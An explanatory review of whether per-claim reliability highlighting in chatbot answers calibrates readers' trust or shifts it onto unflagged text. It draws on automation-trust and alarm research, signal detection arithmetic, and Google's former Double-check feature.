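# Per-claim reliability displays for language models: do they calibrate trust or shift it onto unmarked text?

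## What per-claim reliability displays are and how their errors are counted

A per-claim reliability display marks each claim or phrase in a text with an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. Researchers and companies have built such displays for chatbots based on large language models, which write fluently and can state a falsehood in the same tone as a fact. Most chatbots already carry a general warning that they can make mistakes, but it doesn't help readers find them. Per-claim displays are meant to show readers where the mistakes are likely to be.

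Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Marie Curie, and the answer appears with some phrases on an orange background (bold type stands in for the orange):

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. In 1903 she won the Nobel Prize in Physics, **which she shared with Ernest Rutherford**. **Her laboratory notebooks are still radioactive.** She died in 1936.

The orange mark on Rutherford is correct, since Curie shared the prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. The orange mark on the notebooks is a mistake, because they are still radioactive. The date of death is wrong but unmarked; Curie died in 1934. A reader who doesn't know these facts sees two orange phrases and some unmarked text, and has to decide how much to believe each.

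### From text to colours

Software produces the colours in three steps. First, it splits the text into claims. The Curie answer has four sentences but five claims, because the second sentence states both that Curie won the prize and with whom. Next, a program called a claim scorer gives each claim a factuality score, which estimates how likely the claim is to be true, for instance by comparing the claim with a source document or by using the language model's own probabilities. Finally, the software uses one or more thresholds to convert the scores into colours.

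If scores run from 0 to 1, the five claims might get 0.96 (birth), 0.93 (the prize), 0.22 (Rutherford), 0.41 (the notebooks) and 0.71 (death). With a threshold of 0.5, claims that score below it turn orange, and the answer looks as it does above. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 removes the mistaken flag on the notebooks. Raising it to 0.75 flags the wrong date of death, but in a longer answer it would also flag every true claim that scores between 0.5 and 0.75. No threshold prevents both mistaken flags and missed errors unless every true claim scores higher than every false one.

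The size of the pieces a display scores affects both what it marks and how its errors are counted. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared marks on whole phrases with marks on single terms. At the phrase level, one wrong term lowers the score of the entire phrase, so the colour also covers some true words. Two of the five claims about Curie are false (40%), but a program that scored whole sentences would count two false out of four (50%). Error rates from two displays are therefore hard to compare unless both divide the text in the same way.

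### The main designs

The simplest design flags only the doubtful phrases. In Do and colleagues' version, parts of the answer with a score below 0.5 get a coloured background and the rest stays plain. A claim with a score of 0.51 then looks the same as one with a score of 0.99, and in a working product both may look the same as a claim that was never scored.

Another design colours every phrase, on a scale that ran from red at 0 to green at 1 in the same experiments. This is a graded display, meaning it has three or more levels of likelihood, so a reader can tell a barely acceptable claim from a well-supported one. A variant shows the number next to a coloured underline. If the scorer skips a passage, the reader can at least see the gap in the colouring.

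A third option is one score for the whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, built one by asking the model for a percentage along with its answer and showing the uncertainty as a red bar. They object to relying on such a score because a single answer can mix firm general facts with shaky details. If the Curie answer were marked 65%, the reader would not know which parts to doubt, or even whether the number means that 35% of the answer is doubtful.

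People interpret confidence scores in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users about designs that showed a confidence level for each response. Some took a percentage as the probability that the response was correct. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between interpretations during the interview. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the response, so the user didn't need to. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is. Marking claims one at a time should remove some of the confusion, since "65% of this is accurate" makes little sense for a single date, but it wouldn't correct the belief that a high score means somebody has checked.

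Villavicencio and colleagues also tested two finer designs. One divides the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and shows these as linked boxes, each with an uncertainty figure. The other shades individual words red, using a darker shade for words the model gave a lower probability, and lets the reader adjust the threshold to highlight only the most uncertain words. With word shading, the reader still has to work out which claim is in doubt.

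### Counting the errors

Every claim is either true or false, and the display either flags it or doesn't. That gives four outcomes, which researchers on alarms have long analysed with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well a detector separates signals from noise. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, works through an alarm that faces 100 events, 40 of them real signals. Put false claims in place of signals and flags in place of alarms, and the numbers come out like this:

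| | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Hit: 32 | False alarm: 24 |
| Not flagged | Miss: 8 | Correct silence: 36 |

The columns give the rates that describe the scorer:

- The hit rate is the share of false claims that get a flag: 32 of 40, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the share of false claims that get none: 8 of 40, or 20%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that get a flag by mistake: 24 of 60, or 40%.

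The base rate is the share of all claims that are false before any flagging, in this case 40%.

A reader needs different figures from these, because the reader can see a claim's row (flagged or unflagged) but not its column (true or false). For an orange phrase, the relevant figure is the predictive value of a flag, which is the probability that a flagged claim is false, here 32 of 56, or 57%. For plain text, it is the predictive value of no flag, which is the probability that an unflagged claim is true, here 36 of 44, or 82%. Nearly one unmarked claim in five is therefore wrong in this example, even though the scorer catches four errors out of five.

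Bayes' theorem connects the two sets of numbers. With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

- predictive value of a flag = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))
- predictive value of no flag = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*)

The base rate appears in both formulas, so the same scorer can be much more useful on some text than on other text. If the hit rate stays at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 40%, but the language model improves until only 5% of its claims are false, then 50 of every 1,000 claims are false. The scorer flags 40 of them, along with 380 of the 950 true ones. The scorer hasn't changed, but fewer than 10% of the claims it flags are now false, and the unmarked claims have become more reliable, with about 98% of them true.

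That 98% is only a small improvement, because the model is right 95% of the time and a scorer that never flagged anything would leave text that is 95% true. Judging a display therefore requires comparing the predictive value of no flag with the accuracy of the text before flagging, which are 98% and 95% here, and 82% and 60% in Schuler's numbers.

Laboratory studies tend to fall at the end of this range that favours flags. Schuler notes that dangerous events are usually rare in the real world and that experimenters raise their frequency. Errors are also common in the language-model experiments. Do and colleagues wrote an answer that was about half inaccurate and assigned the factuality scores by hand, and Villavicencio and colleagues used eight medical questions, four with wrong answers from the model. With errors that common, even a mediocre scorer's flags would be right fairly often, but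 the same scorer's flags would be wrong much more often on a mostly accurate answer.

A false claim can go unmarked because it got a good score or because the scorer never examined it, and both are misses for the reader. Suppose there are ten false claims, and the scorer examines six and flags five. A developer who counts only the examined claims will report a miss rate of one in six, but the reader's miss rate is five in ten.

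### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 paper on automation defines trust as the attitude that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces, and over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong.

People can trust a system without acting on everything it tells them. Do and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues in which users of a bird identification app generally trusted it, but evaluated its answers carefully and disregarded those they couldn't verify. A trust questionnaire therefore can't establish whether people will accept a false claim. This matters when comparing experiments, because Do and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust on a seven-point scale, whereas Villavicencio and colleagues recorded behaviour, such as whether participants'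 answers agreed with the model's and whether they searched the web.

Alarm researchers further divide the behaviour into compliance and reliance on silence, a distinction Schuler takes from Joachim Meyer. Compliance is acting on an alarm. Reliance on silence is carrying on as if all is well because there is no alarm. A reader complies with a flag by doubting the claim it marks, and relies on silence by accepting a claim because it is unmarked.

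Alarm researchers usually call reliance on silence "reliance", and Schuler uses "dependence" for the two behaviours together. In an alarm study, "reliance fell" means that people became less willing to take silence as a sign of safety, though they may have gone on responding to every alarm.

People can also cross-check a system's output by looking at independent evidence before they accept or reject it. A chatbot's reader might open a source, for example. Schuler points out that cross-checking takes effort and delays the response, so a false alarm takes up some of the reader's time. A miss is worse in one respect, because a reader who takes the absence of a flag as permission not to check has no prompt to look again.

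"Calibration" has two meanings. Score calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When it is good, about 80% of the claims scored 80% are true. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Good scores don't guarantee well-placed trust, since a reader may treat every claim scored 80% as certain. Calibrated scores also don't always help readers find false claims. If 60% of a model's claims are true, a scorer that gives every claim 60% has perfect score calibration but doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

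### Displays in actual chatbots

The best-known product example is Google's "Double-check response" feature, which Google introduced in September 2023 for Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Users pressed a button to check an answer against material on the web, and colours then appeared on the finished answer. According to Google's earlier help text, green meant that Google Search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant that it had found content likely to be different, or no relevant content. No highlight meant that the system had too little information to evaluate the statement, or that the statement was not intended to convey a fact.

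Readers might misread these categories. Orange covered both contradicted claims and claims with no match. A lack of highlighting did not mean that a claim was reliable, and the feature skipped some content, such as code and tables. Green meant only that a claim was similar to something on the web, which did not make it true. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in its collection of design examples for AI products, presented the colours as a good way to express uncertainty and noted that a pop-up explained them.

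Google seems to have withdrawn the feature. Its current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes a Sources button that opens a panel of links and doesn't mention coloured statements. A regional Google help index still lists "double-check responses", so the date of the withdrawal is unclear. The reason is also unclear. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* recommends verifying important information and using search with cited sources. It warns that the model can express high confidence in wrong answers, but mentions no per-claim score. Source links help readers check claims, but readers still have to decide which claims to check.

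### Three positions

Supporters of per-claim displays think that readers who can see which claims are doubtful will trust each claim roughly as much as it deserves. Critics think readers will learn to look for flags and accept any claim without one, making them more likely to believe the errors the scorer misses. Others doubt that alarm research offers much evidence for either side, because it mostly concerns devices whose error rates are stable and can be checked, while the error rates of a language model with a claim scorer may be neither stable nor checkable.

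## The case that reliability displays calibrate trust

Supporters of per-claim displays can draw on a theory of trust that predates chatbots, and on experiments in which people had to decide when to follow an imperfect machine. The theory comes from Lee and See, whose definition of trust appears above. They wrote mainly about autopilots, factory controllers and similar equipment, but their central ideas apply to text with little adjustment.

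### Lee and See's framework

Lee and See begin *Trust in automation* with two ways of using a machine badly, misuse and disuse, terms they take from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when it can't do the job. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers. A chatbot user can make either mistake, by copying a false date into an essay or by rejecting a correct answer.

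Misuse and disuse can both arise when trust doesn't match what the system can do. Lee and See draw this as a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. On the diagonal, trust equals capability and is well calibrated. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Raising trust therefore helps only people who start below the diagonal.

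A person's trust can match a system's overall reliability and still lead to poor decisions. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's claims are true and a user is 80% confident in each one. The user is right about the chatbot overall, but trusts an invented quotation as much as the name of a capital city. Lee and See have two further concepts for this problem.

Resolution is how finely a user's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If some claims are 30% likely to be true and others 99%, but the user's trust varies only between 75% and 85%, resolution is poor.

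Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, someone might trust a chatbot's grammar but not its legal citations. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls with the system's capability, including when a change of situation makes the system better or worse at its task.

People seem able to trust in this selective way. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. An experiment by Montgomery and Sorkin is closer to a per-claim display. It used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources.

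People learn about reliability slowly from experience. Lee and See report that a fault lowers trust most at first, but that trust takes time to recover even after the system has recovered. The trust of people who learn from a system's failures will therefore lag behind its current performance. Supporters of displays can argue that a reliability score next to each claim removes this delay.

Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust:

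- Performance is what the automation does, including its past record. For a claim scorer, this would include its hit rate.
- Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. A user might want to know how a scorer arrives at its scores.
- Purpose is why the designers built the automation, and whether people are using it as intended. A scorer built to check biographies may be a poor guide to drug doses.

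Trust based on several of these tends to be more robust than trust based on one. Colouring a phrase mostly conveys expected performance, so a display with only colour leaves out much of what Lee and See think people need.

Their first design recommendation is to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They also advise designers to:

- show how the automation has performed in the past, and how its performance depended on the situation;
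- reveal intermediate results in a form that users can understand;
- make the algorithms simpler where possible;
- explain what the automation is for;
- train people in its expected reliability and how it works; and
- take care with human-like features, such as speech.

Lee and See call this guidance tentative. They add that evaluators should assess specificity and resolution as well as calibration, especially when performance varies a lot with context. Chatbot performance varies this way, as in the Curie example.

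The framework also gives supporters reason for caution, because people base their trust on more than analysis. They also rely on reputation, the category a thing seems to belong to and how it makes them feel. Lee and See describe studies in which cool colours and a balanced layout made websites seem more trustworthy, although neither had any obvious connection with the site's quality. Neat green highlighting could also increase trust, regardless of how accurate the underlying scores are.

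### Why one general warning isn't enough

The main argument for per-claim displays is that they are specific. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes might lower a user's trust overall, which could help someone who trusted the chatbot too much, but it gives no reason to trust one claim less than another.

Scoring each claim separately could help readers find more errors than an overall error rate would. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, of which two are false on average, and the reader has time to check three. A reader who knows only the overall error rate may as well pick three at random, and will find 0.6 errors on average. Now suppose a well-calibrated scorer rates three claims as 50% likely to be true and the other seven as about 93% likely. The expected number of errors is still two, but checking the three low-scoring claims finds 1.5 of them on average and leaves 0.5 among the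 other seven.

The scores can also help a reader decide how much to check. Checking a claim is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the claim is false, *L* is the cost of believing it if it is false, and *c* is the cost of checking it. Say that believing a false claim costs ten minutes of rework, and that a check takes three minutes and always settles the question. If every claim has a 20% chance of being false, the expected loss from accepting one is two minutes. No check is worth three minutes, so the reader accepts all ten claims and loses 20 minutes on average. With the scores, the expected loss is five minutes for each doubtful claim and less than one minute for each of the others. The reader checks three claims, which takes nine minutes, and loses another five on average to the errors that remain, for a total of 14.

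If a false claim wasted 20 minutes, a reader who knew only the overall error rate would have reason to check all ten claims, which would take 30 minutes. A reader with the scores would still have reason to check only three, and the average total would be 19 minutes. In both cases, the general warning leads the reader to treat every claim the same way, while the scores let the reader concentrate on the doubtful ones.

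The calculation assumes that the scores are accurate and that people use them sensibly. Whether claim scorers for language models are accurate enough is a separate problem, but older experiments offer evidence about how people use reliability information.

Telling people how accurate an AI system is overall can do little to help them use it well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its predictions, they answered only 49.8% of questions correctly, and 48.8% when the predictions came with explanations. If the system performed as well as its record, participants could have done much better by accepting every prediction. They seem to have relied partly on their own confidence. Each one-point rise in a participant's initial confidence reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting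 prediction by about 42%. The experiment doesn't establish that a score for each prediction would have worked better.

### Pilots with an icing aid

Some of the strongest evidence for case-by-case reliability information comes from aviation, where ice on an aircraft can make it lose lift and stall. An earlier study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches involving ice. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the condition, and nine had a command display that recommended an action. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. Such an aid would be much safer if pilots could tell when to ignore it.

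McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a way to help pilots calibrate their trust in a decision aid. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continually updated information about the system's confidence in its ability to do its task.

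The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse a first response to the ice that wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

This is close to a direct test of the argument from specificity, because the pilots in the comparison group knew the aid's overall reliability, the equivalent of a general warning with a number attached, and still did worse. The result on stalls also concerns what happened to the aircraft, which matters more than how pilots rated their trust.

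The pilots with updated information were more willing to abandon a response that wasn't working. This may be the most useful finding for supporters, because critics worry that people who see a reliability display will stop thinking for themselves. If that had happened here, these pilots should have been slower to change their response.

The experiment provides limited evidence about text because it involved 30 experts, one aid and one kind of decision, whereas a chatbot's answer may contain dozens of claims on different subjects. The updated display also gave pilots continual information about confidence, so it is a better precedent for a display that scores every claim than for one that flags a few phrases and leaves the rest unmarked.

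### Showing reliability in other tasks

A Canadian defence research project found that people can have trouble working out a system's reliability for themselves. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises the project's experiments, including work by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on devices that help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the soldier's gun sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target could be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend without a working transponder. The soldier then has to decide how much weight to give the missing reply, much as a reader does with the missing mark on unmarked text.

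Wang and colleagues measured reliance from participants' decisions to shoot. They calculated how ready to shoot a participant should be in each condition, given the frequency of enemies and the rewards for right and wrong decisions. They then compared this with what the participant did to identify over-reliance or under-reliance on the device.

Participants struggled to estimate how reliable the device was. Those who believed it was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, so a mistaken estimate could lead to poor decisions. Bryant reports that when the experimenters told participants the device's true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

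This supports telling people about reliability, though not necessarily claim by claim, because the figure described the system in general. It also complicates the case against general information, since an accurate number can evidently help in some tasks even if a vague warning doesn't. Chatbot users might need to know how often unmarked claims are true, as well as which claims are flagged.

A later experiment in the same project compared ways of presenting reliability. A graphic that faded as reliability fell made participants better at telling friends from enemies. Participants also relied on the identifications more appropriately when the reliability information was combined with them than when the two were shown separately. This is some support for colouring the claim instead of showing a number elsewhere on the screen.

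Spain and Bliss tested confidence that changed from one decision to the next. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), 41 students looked for hidden targets in simulated radar images, each of which they saw for one second. An aid then gave its confidence that a target was present as 75%, 50% or 25%. The figures were accurate: 75% of the images with a 75% rating did contain a target, and so on. With high-quality images, the students responded as follows:

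| Aid's stated confidence | Images students said had a target | Empty images students said had a target |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% |

The middle column follows the aid's confidence closely, as supporters would hope. Spain and Bliss regard the last column as a drawback of showing confidence, since students' false alarm rate was higher when the aid was more confident. Part of that increase is reasonable, however. When three images in four contain a target, it makes sense to lean towards reporting one, and there are fewer empty images to get wrong. The students made about four false alarms per 24 images at 75% confidence, and about five at each of the lower levels.

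The results for low-quality images were more awkward for supporters. Spain and Bliss had told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. When the aid displayed 75% confidence, students who thought it was advanced reported a target 85% of the time, compared with 74% for those who thought it was obsolete. The displayed confidence was equally accurate for both groups. A chatbot company's reputation might likewise change how users respond to the same score.

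### Better calibration without better decisions

The main objection comes from an experiment on AI advice that predates today's chatbots. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, participants saw details such as age, education and occupation, made a prediction, received help from a machine-learning model, and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. After 20 practice rounds, they did this 40 times and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

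Half the participants also saw how often the model was right about similar people, for example "8 times out of 10". Zhang and colleagues had checked that these figures matched the model's real accuracy. In some conditions, participants could not see the model's prediction when they chose whether to let the model decide.

The scores calibrated trust. Participants who saw them chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and there were signs that they chose it less often when its confidence was below 60%. The effect held even for participants who couldn't see the prediction. Participants who didn't see the scores trusted the model about equally at every confidence level, even though they were told after each round whether it had been right.

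Final decisions were no more accurate with the scores than without them. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model's confidence was low, participants working with it were no more accurate than the model alone, though Zhang and colleagues had expected them to be.

They suggest this happened because people and the model found the same cases difficult. Suppose that, at a given confidence level, the model is right in a share *a* of cases, the person in a share *h*, and both in a share *s*. The question has only two possible answers, so when the person and the model disagree, exactly one is right. The model alone is right in *a* − *s* of cases, and the person alone in *h* − *s*. If *a* is greater than *h*, the model is right in more of the disagreements than the person is.

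In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model was more accurate than the participants at every confidence level, though by less when its confidence was low. Unless participants had some other way of knowing when they were right, they would have done best to choose the model's prediction every time. A low score was a good reason to doubt the model, but their own prediction was usually no better. When the score was high, participants had good reason to trust the model, but they seldom disagreed with it anyway, so the extra trust changed few decisions.

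Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a version of the model without marital status, the most informative detail, and telling them they had information the model lacked. The model's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83% in testing, and participants' final decisions didn't improve relative to the model's. With a fairly small sample of 36 people who saw scores and 36 who didn't, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that better trust calibration automatically leads to better decisions.

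Defenders of per-claim displays can reply that chatbot users can look up the answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants could only choose between two predictions about the salary of someone in the census. Someone who doubts the date a chatbot gives for Marie Curie's death can check an encyclopaedia, which may be right even when the reader and the chatbot are both wrong. A low score shows readers which claims to check.

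The reply depends on people checking. A reader who sees an orange phrase and replaces it with a guess is in much the same position as the participants in the income experiment. For readers who don't check, the benefit depends on whether they know things the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues think confidence scores could improve decisions if people and the model had different areas of knowledge. A historian reading about Curie, for example, might benefit without opening a source.

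### What helped the pilots

McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had advantages over an ordinary chatbot user. As instructors, they already knew how to fly an approach and how an aircraft should respond, so they could recognise when something wasn't working. They also used the same aid for 28 approaches, so they could repeatedly compare its confidence with what happened.

The pilots could also see the consequences of a mistake. If a response to the ice failed, they could see it in the aircraft's behaviour and try something else, and the aircraft might stall if they didn't correct the problem. Participants in the other experiments received similar feedback artificially. Zhang and colleagues told people after every round whether they and the model had been right, and Spain and Bliss told students whether each of their 192 decisions was correct.

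Feedback of this kind is central to Lee and See's account, in which people rely on a system, observe the result and adjust their trust. The system's errors also need to follow some pattern. Lee and See describe experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant fault, because operators could learn to work around the constant one. It is disputed whether users can learn the errors of language models and claim scorers in the same way. A reader who accepts the wrong date for Curie's death may never discover the mistake, and so can't use it to judge the next score.

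## The case that flags shift trust onto unmarked text

Critics of per-claim displays worry mostly about the unmarked text. Readers of a plain chatbot answer have a reason to be wary of all of it. When a few phrases are highlighted in orange, readers may assume that the software has found the mistakes. They might then check an unmarked error, such as a wrong date for Marie Curie's death, less carefully than they would have with no display.

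The theory behind this worry comes from research on alarms.

### Alarms and silence

Joachim Meyer proposed the distinction between compliance with warnings and reliance on silence after an experiment with students. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students did a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production process, with a warning indicator that was either on or off. The warnings were valid for some students and not for others. Students partly adjusted to how valid their warnings were, but those with invalid warnings were still responding to them at the end. They found the warnings hardest to ignore when the indicator was integrated with the information they were judging.

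Colouring a phrase integrates the warning with the claim about as closely as possible, because nobody can read the claim without seeing the colour. In the Canadian research on combat identification, integration helped people use accurate reliability information. Meyer's result suggests that it would also make bad flags harder to ignore.

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) explains the distinction with a cockpit warning about carburettor ice, which can make an engine fail. When the warning is on, the predictive value of the alarm (the chance that there is ice) matters to the pilot. When it is off, the predictive value of silence (the chance that there is no ice) matters instead. One can be high while the other is low.

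An ideal user would therefore keep the two responses separate. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler write in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance on silence only on how often silence is right. A reader who learns that orange phrases are usually wrong has good reason to check them, but still doesn't know how many errors remain in the plain text.

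### The cry-wolf effect

People who experience many false alarms may respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) mentions a rig disaster whose death toll may have been higher because the crew had switched off the general alarm to keep false alarms from waking people at 3 a.m. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a 2016 dissertation, connects the effect to Lee and See's theory, arguing that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust.

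Most people respond to unreliable alarms about as often as they expect the alarms to be true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants did this. If 70% of alarms were true, they responded to roughly 70%. The other 10% or so responded to all alarms or to none.

If 70% of alarms are true and people can't tell which ones, those who respond to every alarm make the right choice 70% of the time. Matching their response rate to the alarms' reliability, by responding to a random 70% of them, lowers that to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

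A designer can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real events. Wickens and Colcombe tested this trade-off in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, which reports two experiments with student pilots. The pilots had to keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close.

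In the first experiment, the basic on/off alert caught 36 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In the second, Wickens and Colcombe made the alert more sensitive, and it caught 42 of 46 and gave 16 false alarms. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 78% to 72%, while the share of silences that were correct rose from 71% to 82%.

The pilots' behaviour changed in the same directions. They complied less with the more sensitive system, but their tracking improved. Wickens and Colcombe had expected this improvement if pilots watched the traffic less while the alert was silent. Detection also became more accurate, so the change benefited the pilots overall.

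If the designer of a text display adjusts the scorer to miss fewer errors, readers have more reason to accept unmarked text and less reason to take each flag seriously. They may then be less likely to notice the errors the scorer still misses.

As with claim scorers, a larger share of alarms are false when real problems are rare. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alarms may be false.

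However, the cry-wolf effect doesn't always appear. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data from 497 real-world alerts, 47% of them false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more alerts or respond more slowly to true ones. They often acted before the alert, so they were evidently watching the traffic independently. A reader who knows a subject well might treat flags similarly.

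Whether people can check an alarm also affects whether they ignore it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with a simulated chemical plant. When participants couldn't check whether an alarm was true, many ignored alarms that were usually false. Far fewer ignored them when they could check, even if checking took more effort. But when their other task became more demanding, they began ignoring alarms again. Chatbot readers can usually check a claim, though many use a chatbot to save time.

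### What the pooled experiments found

Schuler combined data from 22 studies to see how closely people's behaviour follows an aid's reliability. The studies came from a search of six digital libraries for work published between 1996 and 2021, which returned more than 20,000 separate records. In each study, participants did two tasks at once, with an imperfect alarm to help with one of them.

Schuler separated blind responses, in which people followed the aid without looking at other evidence, from cross-checking. A 10-percentage-point increase in the predictive value of an alarm went with an increase of about 7.4 points in blind compliance (a coefficient of 0.74). Blind reliance on silence rose with the predictive value of silence, with a coefficient of 0.89. People cross-checked less as either predictive value improved.

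| Response | Average rate | Change for each 10-point rise in predictive value | Articles with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an alarm blindly | 44% | +7.4 points | 12 |
| Cross-checking an alarm | 59% | −5.2 points | 3 |
| Accepting silence blindly | 60% | +8.9 points | 9 |
| Cross-checking silence | 35% | −9.0 points | 2 |

These results support the first half of the critics' argument, because people respond to silence as well as to alarms, and check less when silence is more reliable. Schuler estimates that people switched from mostly checking alarms to mostly accepting them when alarms were right about 70% of the time, and made the same switch for silence at about 60%. Unmarked text from a current chatbot would usually be right well over 60% of the time, so readers who behaved like these participants would leave most of it unchecked.

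The findings on checking are weaker than those on blind responses because they come from two or three articles. The coefficients for blind compliance and blind reliance did not differ significantly, so the results don't establish that people are more sensitive to how reliable the absence of a warning is than to how reliable a warning is. Schuler also averaged results over whole experiments, which hides any changes as participants gained experience.

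A larger gap in the critics' case is that the coefficients come from comparing better aids with worse ones, while the critics' claim is about adding an aid where there was none. People might check unmarked text less with a good scorer than with a poor one, but still check it as much as they would an answer with no flags.

### Whether bad flags also reduce trust in unmarked text

If compliance with flags and reliance on silence were independent, mistaken flags would make readers doubt only flags. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two are independent in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They asked 32 students to do a tracking task with a joystick while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and to press a key whenever its value left a safe range.

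The main experiment had 80 trials, 40 of them with a failure. One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect aid that gave a spoken alert at each failure. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60% of trials.

Misses had no apparent effect on compliance. Participants with the miss-prone aid responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Participants with the aid that gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, probably because they looked at the gauge first.

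False alarms, however, affected both responses. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so participants could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But during those periods they tracked worse than participants with the perfect aid, and worse even than those with no aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these participants were still monitoring the gauge. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, suggested the same but had too little statistical power to be conclusive.

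Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because people see at once that an alarm was false, but may notice a miss late or never. The alarms may also have interrupted the tracking, since this aid gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials.

Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when a system made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits and decided whether each contained a 3. Before each image, a red or green cue indicated whether a 3 was likely to be there. When red cues were right 95% of the time, students relied on both red and green cues. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students didn't rely on green cues at all. Green cues were right 90% of the time in both conditions. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no effect on how students responded to red ones.

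Noticeability can't fully explain this result, because students saw a cue on every trial and learned afterwards whether their answer was correct. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so they stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as they have any reason to doubt the system.

It is hard to say how poor the alarms must be before this happens. Pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study seem to have relied more on silence with alerts that were right 72% of the time, while students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study didn't rely on green cues when red ones were right 75% of the time. The tasks and measures differed, so neither figure is a good guide for a text display.

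This evidence is mixed for the critics. A display with many mistaken flags might not make readers complacent, because they could lose confidence in the whole display. That would protect them from over-reliance, but the display would be of little use.

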